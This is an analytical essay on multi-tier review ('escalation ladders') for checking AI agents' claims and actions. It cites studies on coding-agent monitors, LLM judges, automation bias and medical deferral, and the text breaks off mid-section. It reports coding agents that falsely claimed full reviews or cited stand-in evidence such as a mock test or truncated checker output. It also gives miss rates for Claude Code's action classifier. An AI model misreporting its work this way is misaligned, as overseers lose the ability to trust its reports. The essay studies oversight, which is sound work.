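# Escalation ladders whose higher tiers are not more reliable than lower ones

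## What is an escalation ladder, and what does it assume about its higher tiers?

An escalation ladder is an ordered series of checks, called tiers, on a statement or an action. If the first tier flags a case as suspect or cannot decide it, the case goes to the second, and may then go to a third. Hospitals build such ladders when they let a diagnostic program handle routine scans and send the uncertain ones to a radiologist. Software firms build them to monitor AI systems that write code, with a program screening what the system does and an engineer reviewing whatever the program flags. Higher tiers come later in the order and usually cost more money or take more time. Designers commonly assume that higher tiers are also more accurate, so that their verdicts settle the matter, but this can be false for a particular ladder.

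### Four checks on one report

Take a coding agent, a large language model (LLM) that edits files and runs commands on a computer with little supervision. It finishes a job and reports that all tests passed and that it changed nothing outside its project folder. Each half of that report is a declaration, meaning a statement by an AI system, or by the people who run it, that can be true or false. The person who receives the report has four ways to check it:

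- A log check compares the report with the record of commands that the agent ran.
- An LLM judge, a second language model, reads the report and the record and gives a verdict.
- A human reviewer reads the report, the changed code and perhaps the judge's verdict.
- An inspector goes to the machine, reruns the tests and compares the files outside the project with a copy from before the job.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a log check of this kind. The researchers asked agents running on twelve different models to review every file in a folder, then searched each transcript for at least one line unique to each file. If no such line appeared in any tool's output, the agent had not read the file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, and in 52.8% of those runs it explicitly claimed a full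 review in its report. Finding the unread files took no judgement, but even this simple check needed a second tier, an LLM judge, to decide whether the wording of a report amounted to a false claim.

A log check also cannot verify what the log does not record. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then corrected or admitted were wrong. They could not classify 56 of them because the records did not establish what state the work had been in. The same problem can arise in the running example, where the log may include the command that ran the tests and its result, but not a file that one of the test scripts wrote elsewhere on the disk.

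The base rate is the share of declarations that are false to begin with. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports and found that 37.24% contained at least one "unfaithful" claim, meaning one that is false or goes beyond what the records support. A report usually contains several claims, so the rate per claim is lower. The published results for their detector imply that it is about one in five.

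With that figure, the rest of the vocabulary fits into a small table. Suppose the agent makes 100 declarations, 20 of them false, and the log check sorts them like this (the counts are invented):

| | Log check flags it | Log check lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration is false | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Declaration is true | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

A flag is a tier's verdict that a declaration is probably false. Sensitivity is the share of false declarations that a check flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of true declarations that it passes, here 64 of 80, also 80%. For comparison, the detector that Yang and colleagues built on a current language model flagged 86.98% of unfaithful claims and passed 97.76% of faithful ones. The 32 flagged declarations form the escalated set and go to the LLM judge. The log check's verdict stands for the other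 68, the kept cases.

Half of the declarations that reach the LLM judge are therefore false, compared with a fifth of those that reached the log check. Four false declarations remain among the kept cases, which no higher tier will review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a ladder in daily use that behaves this way. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and the ladder judges the agent's actions before they run, whereas the running example judges its declarations afterwards. A fast first stage gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a more expensive second stage rereads the same input and reasons about it at length. On 10,000 real actions, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, it raised the share of misses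 from 6.6% to 17%. The second stage therefore raised specificity and lowered sensitivity. The design determined the direction of both changes, because a tier that sees only flagged cases can withdraw flags but not add them. Whether the second stage made the ladder more reliable depends on which type of error does more harm, and 52 cases is a small sample for estimating the miss rate.

### The argument for sending a case up

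Written out in full, the usual argument for escalating has five premises:

1. The higher tier is more accurate on average.
2. It is more accurate on the cases it is sent.
3. It judges independently of the tier below.
4. It keeps its accuracy at the volume it receives.
5. It examines the declaration itself and not a stand-in for it.

Average accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, and even here a more expensive check can do worse. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that reported refunds or bookings that were not in the database. Five LLM judges read the transcripts under five different sets of instructions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones, none scored above 0.65. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs scored 0.83 and ran about 3,300 times faster. The comparison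 slightly favours the classifier, because Advani trained it on labelled examples from the same benchmark. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind today's models, but the result still shows that price is a poor guide to accuracy.

A tier can also be more accurate than the one below it on average but less accurate on the cases escalated to it. Suppose the LLM judge in the running example would be right on 83 of the 100 declarations if it saw them all, while the log check is right on 80. Suppose also that all 17 of the judge's mistakes fall among the 32 escalated cases. The judge is then right on 15 of those, while the log check was right on 16. Escalation therefore produces 79 correct verdicts, compared with 80 from the log check alone. These numbers are contrived, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. A lower tier escalates the cases that are hard for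 it, and they may be hard for the next tier as well. Whether escalation helps depends on the higher tier's conditional reliability, which is how often it is right on the escalated set, given the lower tier's verdicts.

Independence matters because a second verdict adds information only to the extent that it could have differed from the first. An engineer who reads the judge's verdict before opening the code may adopt it. Two tiers can also miss the same problem without communicating, if they work from the same evidence. The second stage in Claude Code receives the same input as the first, with only the final instruction changed, so a fact missing from that input is missing for both. People tend to overlook this when they treat agreement as confirmation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers about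 how they supervise agents. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when the results matched. That confidence is justified only to the extent that the two agents make mistakes on different tasks.

The amount of work that reaches a higher tier also matters. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length review of how to evaluate and run such systems, Jarmak calculates that a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions produces one false alarm in a hundred such actions and 10,000 in a million. An engineer can study the 32 escalated declarations in the running example with some care. If the agent makes 100,000 declarations, the same log check, at the same rates, escalates 32,000, and the engineer's accuracy on the 32 is no evidence of how accurate they would be on that many.

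The last premise is perhaps the easiest to break without noticing. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom checked everything an agent had done. Several treated its plan as an accurate account of its work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed a summary for anything odd. Most of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so it is unclear how common these habits are elsewhere, but they were experienced engineers who used agents frequently. The LLM judges in Advani's study treated confident language as a sign of completion. They gave markedly higher completion scores to transcripts that contained phrases like "successfully updated", whether or not anything had been updated.

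Yang and colleagues collected cases in which an agent relied on a stand-in that was a genuine result but didn't support the agent's claim. One agent rebuilt a plugin and ran a start-up test against a mock version of the host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The plugin hung at the next attempt. Another agent cut a code checker's output down to a line containing "No fixes applied" and reported "All clean", though the line showed only that the checker had run. A reviewer who asked either agent for evidence would have received a real test result.

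In the running example, a reviewer who confirms that the tests passed learns nothing about files outside the project. Even the inspector examines a kind of stand-in, the machine's current state. If the agent altered a file and later restored it, the comparison with the old copy shows no difference.

### Deferral as a safety mechanism

Designers of medical AI state the assumption most openly. They use the term deferral when the machine gives no verdict on a case and leaves it to a clinician. Azad, Krumholz and Saria (2026) call this a "first-class safety mechanism" in *Nature Medicine*, as quoted by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues in the 2026 version of *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) describes deferring uncertain cases to a human expert as a "promising paradigm to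 ensure clinical safety". Under *RAISE* (2023), earlier guidance for radiology, outputs that fail a quality check go to the most suitable expert clinician as a fail-safe, though the guidance adds that deferral reduces risk without removing it and can delay care.

Such proposals depend on how well clinicians decide after the AI defers to them, which researchers seldom measure. As Jabbour and colleagues point out, researchers mostly evaluate deferral by simulation, inserting decisions that people made without AI wherever the AI would have deferred. This assumes that clinicians who know the AI has declined to answer decide just as they would without it, which Jabbour and colleagues' own experiment found to be not quite true.

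Researchers also make this assumption when they interpret disagreements between two tiers. In *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026), a model assessor rated 98.5% of 400 exercise plans safe, while clinicians who reviewed 80 of the plans gave a favourable safety rating in 80.6% of cases. The gap is hard to interpret because, as the paper stresses, the samples and rating scales differ. The paper nonetheless advises readers to treat the clinicians' figure as the more clinically meaningful one. It has a decent reason, since the assessor used a checklist drawn from each participant's record and could catch only dangers that the record contained. But that limitation doesn't establish how often the clinicians were right. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of language models in clinical decisions, is stricter. Because there is no validated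 standard for when deferral is appropriate, it counts a deferred case as a non-decision and gives the model no credit for a correct action.

Guidance for coding agents follows the same pattern. Jarmak recommends fixed rules for exact violations, an LLM judge for cases that need context, and a judge that can act as an agent when the evidence is spread over a long sequence of steps. A named person at the top is responsible for the final verdict. Jarmak calls this order "a design convention" that comes from one practitioner's account and has not been independently measured. Claude Code also ends its ladder with a person, handing control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though paid testers in the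 company's own experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated classifier stopped 89%.

### Cost, authority and accuracy

That advice makes sense because there are reasons to put a person at the top other than better judgment. One is to save resources. If a check that uses few resources can settle most cases, it makes sense to run it first and keep the more demanding one for the rest. Anthropic's two-stage design is largely based on this, since the second stage uses computation for reasoning only when the first has raised a flag. An operator can use this ordering to decide which check to run first, but not which to believe when they disagree.

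Authority is another, since somebody has to be able to close the case and answer for the result. Jarmak says the owner of a verdict must be able to reject the work, demand more evidence, narrow the job or let it resume. A company has good reason to want a person in that position, and may want one there even if a program makes fewer mistakes. But authority over what happens next doesn't determine what already happened. When the engineer in the running example signs off, the code goes into the product, but the signature doesn't change whether the agent wrote to a file outside its project.

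Whether the declaration is true depends only on how accurate the tiers are, and a tier's price and rank are not evidence of its accuracy. That evidence would have to come from escalated cases whose correct answers someone has established by other means, with a count of how often each tier got them right.

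## How reliable must a higher tier be for escalation to help?

Counting correct verdicts on the escalated cases is enough to tell whether a ladder improves on its lower tier. A ladder keeps some cases and escalates the rest, so its accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy of the ladder = (share kept × lower tier's accuracy on the kept cases) + (share escalated × higher tier's accuracy on the escalated cases)

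If the lower tier worked alone, it would have to give a verdict on every case, including the ones it would rather pass up. That verdict is its best guess. The kept cases contribute the same amount with or without the higher tier, so they cancel out when one subtracts the lower tier's accuracy from the ladder's:

gain from escalating = share escalated × (higher tier's accuracy on the escalated cases − accuracy of the lower tier's best guess on them)

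Escalation helps only if the higher tier is more accurate on the escalated cases than the lower tier's best guesses, regardless of the higher tier's average accuracy across all cases.

Suppose a log check sorts 1,000 declarations. It keeps 800 and gets 95% of them right, or 760. It escalates the other 200, where its best guess would be right 60% of the time, or on 120. Alone, it would get 880 right, or 88%. The operator adds a human reviewer who would get 900 right if they read all 1,000, but who gets only 55% of the 200 escalated declarations right, or 110. The ladder therefore gets 760 + 110 = 870 right, or 87%, which is worse than the log check alone. The reviewer's other 790 correct verdicts would be on declarations that the log check keeps.

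Some checks give no verdict when they can't decide. Escalation then helps only if the higher tier is more accurate than the default the operator would otherwise apply. If a quarter of the undecided declarations are false, accepting all of them unread is right 75% of the time, so sending them to a reviewer who is right on 70% of them adds errors.

In the 1980s, Hershey and colleagues similarly found that adding a second medical test can make the overall diagnosis worse, according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024). Whether it does depends on how common the disease is, how accurate each test is, how strongly the results depend on each other and how much each outcome is valued.

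One can also apply the condition case by case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied cascades, which are ladders of automated classifiers, in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* They proved that the best rule for a pair of classifiers is to escalate a case only when the higher one's chance of being right exceeds the lower one's by more than a margin set by the cost of running the higher one. If an operator would pay for an extra run to gain two percentage points of accuracy, but not for less, the margin is two points, and the operator should not escalate a case where the chances are 60% and 61%.

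Ladders often use a simpler rule that ignores the higher tier and escalates whenever the lower tier's confidence falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that this rule works as well as the best one if the higher tier has its largest advantage on the cases the lower tier is least likely to get right. A higher tier that was equally reliable on every case would meet this condition. The rule fails when the higher tier is a specialist that is excellent on some kinds of case and close to chance on others, because it escalates both kinds when the lower tier's confidence is low.

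### Why the escalated cases are hard for everyone

The log check in the running example escalates a declaration because the log is incomplete or the agent's wording is vague, and an engineer who reviews the file faces the same problem. Jitkrittum and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which the recorded answers for some cases are random. Both classifiers then perform at chance on those cases, but a confidence threshold still escalates the cases, so the operator pays for a second verdict that is no better than the first.

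*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can be much less accurate on the cases it escalates than it is on average. The task was to say whether a photograph from a wildlife camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time, and an AI model was right 97.2% of the time. The researchers had the model defer about 1% of the images, those with scores in a range where the volunteers' past labels suggested that a person would do better. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

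They then showed 80 of the deferred images to 198 people recruited online. Without any information from the model, these participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Their accuracy was 61.9% when they were told that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 96.1%, because the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers had picked the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half. Those differences probably explain part of the drop.

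The participants also had trouble with the same images as the model. They were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, so their accuracy was close to chance where the model needed correcting. At those rates, they would have been right on about 60% of the full deferred set, only slightly better than the model's 57.7%.

A ladder that escalates the least confident answers first may even tend to start with cases that people would also get wrong, before reaching the ones they could correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares an AI's answers on 952 test items with the majority vote of human judges. The AI's average confidence was 0.652 on items that only the humans got right and 0.521 on items that both got wrong.

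Escalating more cases can then do more harm. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a small model to answer questions about clinical trial findings and had it defer its least confident answers to a general model about eight times its size. Alone, the small model answered 92.7% of 1,218 questions correctly. The pair scored 93.4% with 10% of questions deferred, 91.7% with 20%, and 87.7% with 50%. The gain at 10% amounts to eight questions and could easily be chance, but the loss at 50% is well outside the margin of error.

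The larger model cost about eight times as much to run but did worse here, scoring 87.5%, because it had no training on the task. Deferring a random half of the questions to it would have given 90.1%, which is better than deferring the half on which the small model was least confident. The larger model did nearly as well as the small one on the easier questions, and almost all of its disadvantage was on the harder ones, which were the ones the ladder sent it.

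Escalation can beat random deferral and still not improve on the lower tier alone. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model trained to choose commands in a game deferred its least confident choices to a slower reasoning model that was less accurate overall. This worked better than deferring choices at random, so the fast model's confidence carried information about its mistakes. But the pair did not beat the fast model alone at any rate of deferral.

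### Corrected and spoiled verdicts

A higher tier corrects some of the lower tier's mistakes and replaces some of its correct answers with wrong ones. Accuracy on the escalated set combines these two effects, so the table separates them for the 1,000 declarations in the earlier example, using one split consistent with the totals given there.

| | Both right | Only the log check right | Only the reviewer right | Neither right | Total |
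|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the log check | 755 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 800 |
| Escalated to the reviewer | 70 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 200 |

Two identities follow from the table, and they hold for any ladder with two tiers:

- The ladder's gain over its lower tier is the number of escalated cases that only the higher tier gets right, minus the number that only the lower tier gets right. Here it is 40 − 50 = −10, the drop from 880 to 870.
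- The ladder's gain over its higher tier is the number of kept cases that only the lower tier gets right, minus the number that only the higher tier gets right. Here it is 5 − 35 = −30, the gap between 870 and the reviewer's 900.

Cases that both tiers get right or both get wrong don't affect either comparison. This ladder is less accurate than either tier alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity* gives real counts for the same four groups. Of the 952 items, the AI and the human majority were both right on 390, only the AI on 266, only the humans on 85, and neither on 211. Sending everything to the humans would have corrected 85 answers and spoiled 266. An ideal ladder would have escalated only the 85 and raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%. The researchers' own routing rule reached at most 69.3%, a net gain of about four items.

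People who see the AI's answer before giving their own also correct some mistakes and introduce others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares such teams with a perfect chooser, which takes the AI's answer whenever it is right and an unaided person's answer otherwise. Depending on the setting, the teams achieved 21% to 38% of the perfect chooser's improvement over the better of person and AI. On all 23 items the AI got wrong, the teams did worse than people working alone.

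Whether escalation helps also depends on how often the lower tier is wrong about the cases it escalates. Escalation helps if *w* × *c* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *s*, where *w* is the share of the lower tier's best guesses on those cases that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong guesses that the higher tier corrects, and *s* is the share of right guesses that it spoils. In the example, *w* is 0.4, *c* is 40 out of 80 and *s* is 50 out of 120, so the ladder corrects 20% of the escalated verdicts and spoils 25%.

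In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a cheap classifier and an LLM judge grade essays by language learners, and compared the grades with those of human raters. The LLM judge was right on 9.4% of the grades the classifier got wrong, and wrong on 47.2% of those it got right. If those rates held for the grades the classifier escalated, escalation would help only if the classifier was wrong on more than 83% of them. The classifier's confidence was almost useless for finding its errors on these essays, so the classifier had no way to select such a set.

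In the same figures, the ladder beat its higher tier, the LLM judge, by 17.4 percentage points, because it kept grades that the classifier got right and the judge got wrong. Anyone who reports that a ladder improved accuracy needs to say which tier they are comparing it with.

### What an upheld flag is worth

A higher tier's decision to uphold a flag is stronger evidence that the declaration is false if that tier rarely upholds wrong flags.

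If 500 of 10,000 declarations (5%) are false, a lower tier with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 400 of them, along with 950 (10%) of the 9,500 true ones. Only 400 of its 1,350 flags are correct, so a flagged declaration has about a 30% chance of being false.

The flags now go to another tier with the same sensitivity and specificity. If it judges independently, it upholds 80% of the 400 correct flags and 10% of the 950 wrong ones, so 320 of the 415 upheld flags, or 77%, are correct. Suppose instead that it tends to agree with the tier below, and upholds 95% of the correct flags and 70% of the wrong ones. Then only 380 of the 1,045 upheld flags, or 36%, are correct.

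| | False declarations | True declarations | Chance that the declaration is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| After one flag | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| After an independent tier upholds the flag | 320 | 95 | 77% |
| After an agreeing tier upholds the flag | 380 | 665 | 36% |

The agreeing tier upholds more of the correct flags than the independent tier, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that a flag is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which a tier upholds correct and wrong flags. The independent tier is eight times as likely to uphold a correct flag as a wrong one (80% against 10%), while the agreeing tier is only about 1.4 times as likely (95% against 70%). Multiplying the odds of 400 to 950 by each ratio and converting the results to probabilities gives the 77% and 36%. A tier that upheld every flag would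 have a ratio of one and would leave the chance that a flag is correct at 30%.

An operator who tested the two higher tiers separately on all 10,000 declarations might find them equally accurate. The agreeing tier flags 380 of the false declarations that the lower tier caught. If it also flags 20 of the 100 that the lower tier missed, its sensitivity is 400 out of 500, or 0.8. If it flags 285 of the 8,550 true declarations that the lower tier passed, as well as 665 of the 950 that the lower tier flagged, its specificity is 0.9. The independent tier has the same sensitivity and specificity, so the two tiers differ only in which cases they get wrong.

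In statistics, two tests are conditionally dependent if one test's sensitivity and specificity change with the result of the other (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*).

Fanshawe and colleagues published data that let us work out how much a second positive result adds in practice. A hospital laboratory in Oxford tested samples from 1,309 patients twice for traces of blood, which can be a sign of bowel cancer. The first test was positive for 138 patients, of whom 9 (6.5%) had cancer. Both tests were positive for 71 patients, of whom 8 (11%) had cancer. If the second test had been as accurate as the first and independent of it, a second positive would have raised the chance of cancer to about 39%. But the second test was also positive for 63 of the 129 patients whose first result was a false alarm. Only ten patients in the data had cancer,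 so the 11% is rough, but there were enough false alarms to show that the two results were far from independent.

*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends confirming a positive result with a different kind of test, where one exists, rather than repeating the first. For a coding agent, that might mean rerunning the tests on a clean machine instead of asking another judge to read the same log.

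### When one error costs more than the other

So far every wrong verdict has counted the same. In practice a missed false declaration might put broken code into a product, while a false alarm might waste ten minutes of an engineer's time. The next table compares four ways to handle the 1,350 flags from the previous example, measuring harm in units of one false alarm.

| Treatment of the flags | Correct flags withdrawn | Wrong flags upheld | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
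|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold all of them | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Send them to the independent tier | 80 | 95 | 175 | 495 | 1,695 |
| Send them to the agreeing tier | 20 | 665 | 685 | 765 | 1,065 |
| Dismiss all of them | 400 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

If both errors are equally bad, the agreeing tier is worse than dismissing every flag unread. Only 30% of the flagged declarations are false, so dismissing every flag is right 70% of the time, and the agreeing tier is right less often than that. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, both tiers improve on upholding every flag, the independent tier by a wide margin. If a miss is twenty times as bad, both tiers do worse than upholding every flag. The independent tier then does more harm than the agreeing one, even though it makes the fewest mistakes, because it withdraws more correct flags.

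Reviewing flags helps if the harm avoided by removing false alarms outweighs the harm from added misses plus the effort of the review. The independent tier removes 855 false alarms and adds 80 misses, so, ignoring the effort of reading, it helps as long as a miss is less than about 10.7 times as harmful as a false alarm. An operator needs at least a rough estimate of that ratio to judge the tier.

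Escalating to a tier that is better in every respect can still increase one kind of error. Pokharel and colleagues simulated COVID-19 testing of 100,000 people, 20,000 of whom were infected. They assumed that a rapid test had 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, that a laboratory test had 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and that the tests' errors were independent. The rapid test alone missed 6,000 infections and gave 2,400 false positives. When the laboratory test rechecked everyone who had tested positive, false positives fell to 48, but missed infections rose to 7,400. This was more than either test would miss alone, because an infected person had to test positive twice to be counted as infected.

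When the negative results were sent up instead, the ladder missed only 600 infections but gave 3,952 false positives, again more than either test alone. A developer who mostly fears false reports of success might therefore do better to escalate a sample of the declarations that the log check passes, rather than the ones it flags.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured this trade-off with human reviewers at the top of the ladder. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women in England, with more than three years of follow-up. One human reader and an AI tool examined each woman's images. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated the cases where the two disagreed at one centre, and every case that either had flagged at the other. Arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% and lowered sensitivity from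 65.4% to 49.2%. There were roughly 3,900 fewer false alarms and 117 more missed cancers, or about 33 false alarms removed for each additional cancer missed.

Sensitivity looks low throughout because the study counted cancers that doctors found only later, either between screenings or at the next one three years on. Specialists overruled 93 flags that the AI had raised on women who did have cancer, and 80 of those flags were for cancers of this kind, which the original screening had not found. Of the 84 women for whom the researchers knew where the cancer was, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36, so specialists who checked the marked area would have had good grounds to dismiss the flag.

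## Do human reviewers correct the verdicts they are sent, or follow them?

Human reviewers usually receive the lower tier's verdict along with the case. If they always adopted it, the ladder would be exactly as accurate as the lower tier alone. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without weighing the evidence against it. Few reviewers in the experiments accepted every verdict, but the share they accepted varied greatly with the task and with what they saw first.

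### How a verdict can take the place of a review

Suppose the engineer in the running example opens the agent's report and finds a note in which the LLM judge has marked every claim as true. The engineer tends to start from that verdict and adjust it instead of assessing the report afresh, which psychologists call anchoring. They look at what the note mentions, such as the test results, and spend less time on what it leaves out, such as files outside the project. If something seems odd, agreeing with the judge takes one click, while disagreeing means working out what happened and writing it down. Agreeing also gives the engineer an excuse if the report later proves false, because the judge had passed it.

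Many public agencies routinely show reviewers a verdict before they judge the case themselves. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a program that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials see the rating and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never record a judgment of their own. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't show how often the officials were wrong to agree, because the 18% covers only the high-risk ratings and the officials may have had good reason to accept most of the others.

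Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people from Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. Half saw an AI's verdict before giving their own judgment and half saw it afterwards. The statements in each case all supported the same verdict, and the AI's verdict was wrong every time. In this and a second experiment, the wrong verdicts made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging.

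### Narrower searches

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used eye-tracking cameras to study whether AI help changes how readers search mammograms for evidence. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without help, then examined the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cases in which the tool missed a cancer and 14 in which it marked something in a woman who had none.

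The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the cancers that the tool missed, a drop from about ten cancers found to five or six. Their eyes also came to rest slightly less often on the images of these cancers, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

When the tool raised false alarms, by contrast, the readers raised fewer of their own, and their specificity on these images rose from 21% to 39%. It would have fallen if they had simply followed the tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's images, on which the tool had placed three marks. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious there without the tool, but only two did with it. The tool had scored its marks 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and the readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

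If the readers had become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, for whatever reason, they would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The design can't rule this out because every reader did the unaided round first. The eye-tracking results are some evidence against it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that gaze changed only on images where the tool was wrong.

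The fall from 71% to 39% was measured on the cancers the tool missed, which were 14 of the 40 in the set. A tool can still help across all cancers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Both findings can be true because a narrower search is more efficient when the AI has marked the right place, but makes the reader less likely to find a cancer elsewhere.

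An engineer reviewing reports that an LLM judge has already passed may be in a similar position to someone reading a scan with an unmarked cancer. If the judge did not flag a claim, nothing directs the engineer to check it.

### The effort of disagreeing

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions. For each one, participants saw a table from a company report and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves to control the errors. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

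Half of the participants could reject a value with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct one. Having to type made people reject fewer values, as one would expect if they were avoiding work. They accepted more of the wrong values but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to click, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

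An operator who requires engineers to document every declaration they reject, but not those they accept, should expect them to accept more false declarations, even if the engineers are right just as often.

Participants' attitudes to AI and automation made more difference than the design of the task. About 1,230 of them had answered questions about these attitudes a week earlier, in what looked like a separate survey. The more sceptical ones caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of the right values. Similarly, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who had more trust in AI in healthcare tended to accept more of its bad advice.

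Money and early experience had little effect. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, but this did not improve their accuracy. They also made the first three values either all right or all wrong. Participants who had just seen three errors in a row treated the remaining values much as everyone else did.

Some of the mistakes probably had little to do with deference. Participants caught 82% of the values with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. They seem to have lacked the knowledge to judge these values, rather than trusted the AI too much. On another table that required similar knowledge, 79% of them rejected the AI's value even though it was right. The experiment had no group that read the tables without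 a suggested value, so it cannot show how many mistakes came from seeing one.

### The same mistake from a machine and a colleague

If people defer to machines more than to other people, they should correct a colleague's mistake more readily than the same mistake by an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in a preregistered trial with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher received a student's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the suggested grade came from a colleague or from an AI.

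When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair one if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

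Even when the suggested grade was labelled as a colleague's, teachers ended up well over a point away from the fair grade, which they could work out by counting ticks. That gap is perhaps more striking than the effect of the label. Some teachers may have disagreed that every answer was worth two points, and no group graded the work without a suggestion, so we can't attribute the whole gap to anchoring. But a verdict isn't harmless just because a person gave it. An engineer who reads a junior colleague's assessment before opening the files may be drawn towards it almost as strongly as towards a program's.

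Goulas and colleagues also asked teachers what they thought of whoever had suggested the grade. In the harsh case, teachers corrected less when they considered the grader more able and responsible. The researchers calculate that perceived ability could account for about 73% of the AI label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%, though these shares overlap. The responsibility figure is weak evidence for the idea that reviewers let an error stand because they can blame the machine, since teachers answered these questions after grading and may have been justifying what they had done. The figure also does not fit well with the average ratings, which were lower for the AI than for a colleague. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch, who led an earlier mammography study, suggests that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias.

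Teachers' low opinion of AI did not stop them from accepting its grading mistakes. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This can be consistent with Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics did better, because Beck and colleagues compared individuals with different attitudes and Megalokonomou was describing teachers as a group. A group can distrust AI on average while its more sceptical members still catch more errors. The AI label had its clearest effect among teachers who rated themselves as good with technology, though the differences between subgroups are uncertain.

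### Choices that the evidence does not settle

AI systems that rank job applicants can be biased, and employers often rely on a human recruiter to notice. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes two University of Washington studies, one on the AI's bias and one on the human check. In the first, researchers gave three language models real résumés and changed only the applicants' first names. The models preferred white men's names to Black men's names in all 27 comparisons.

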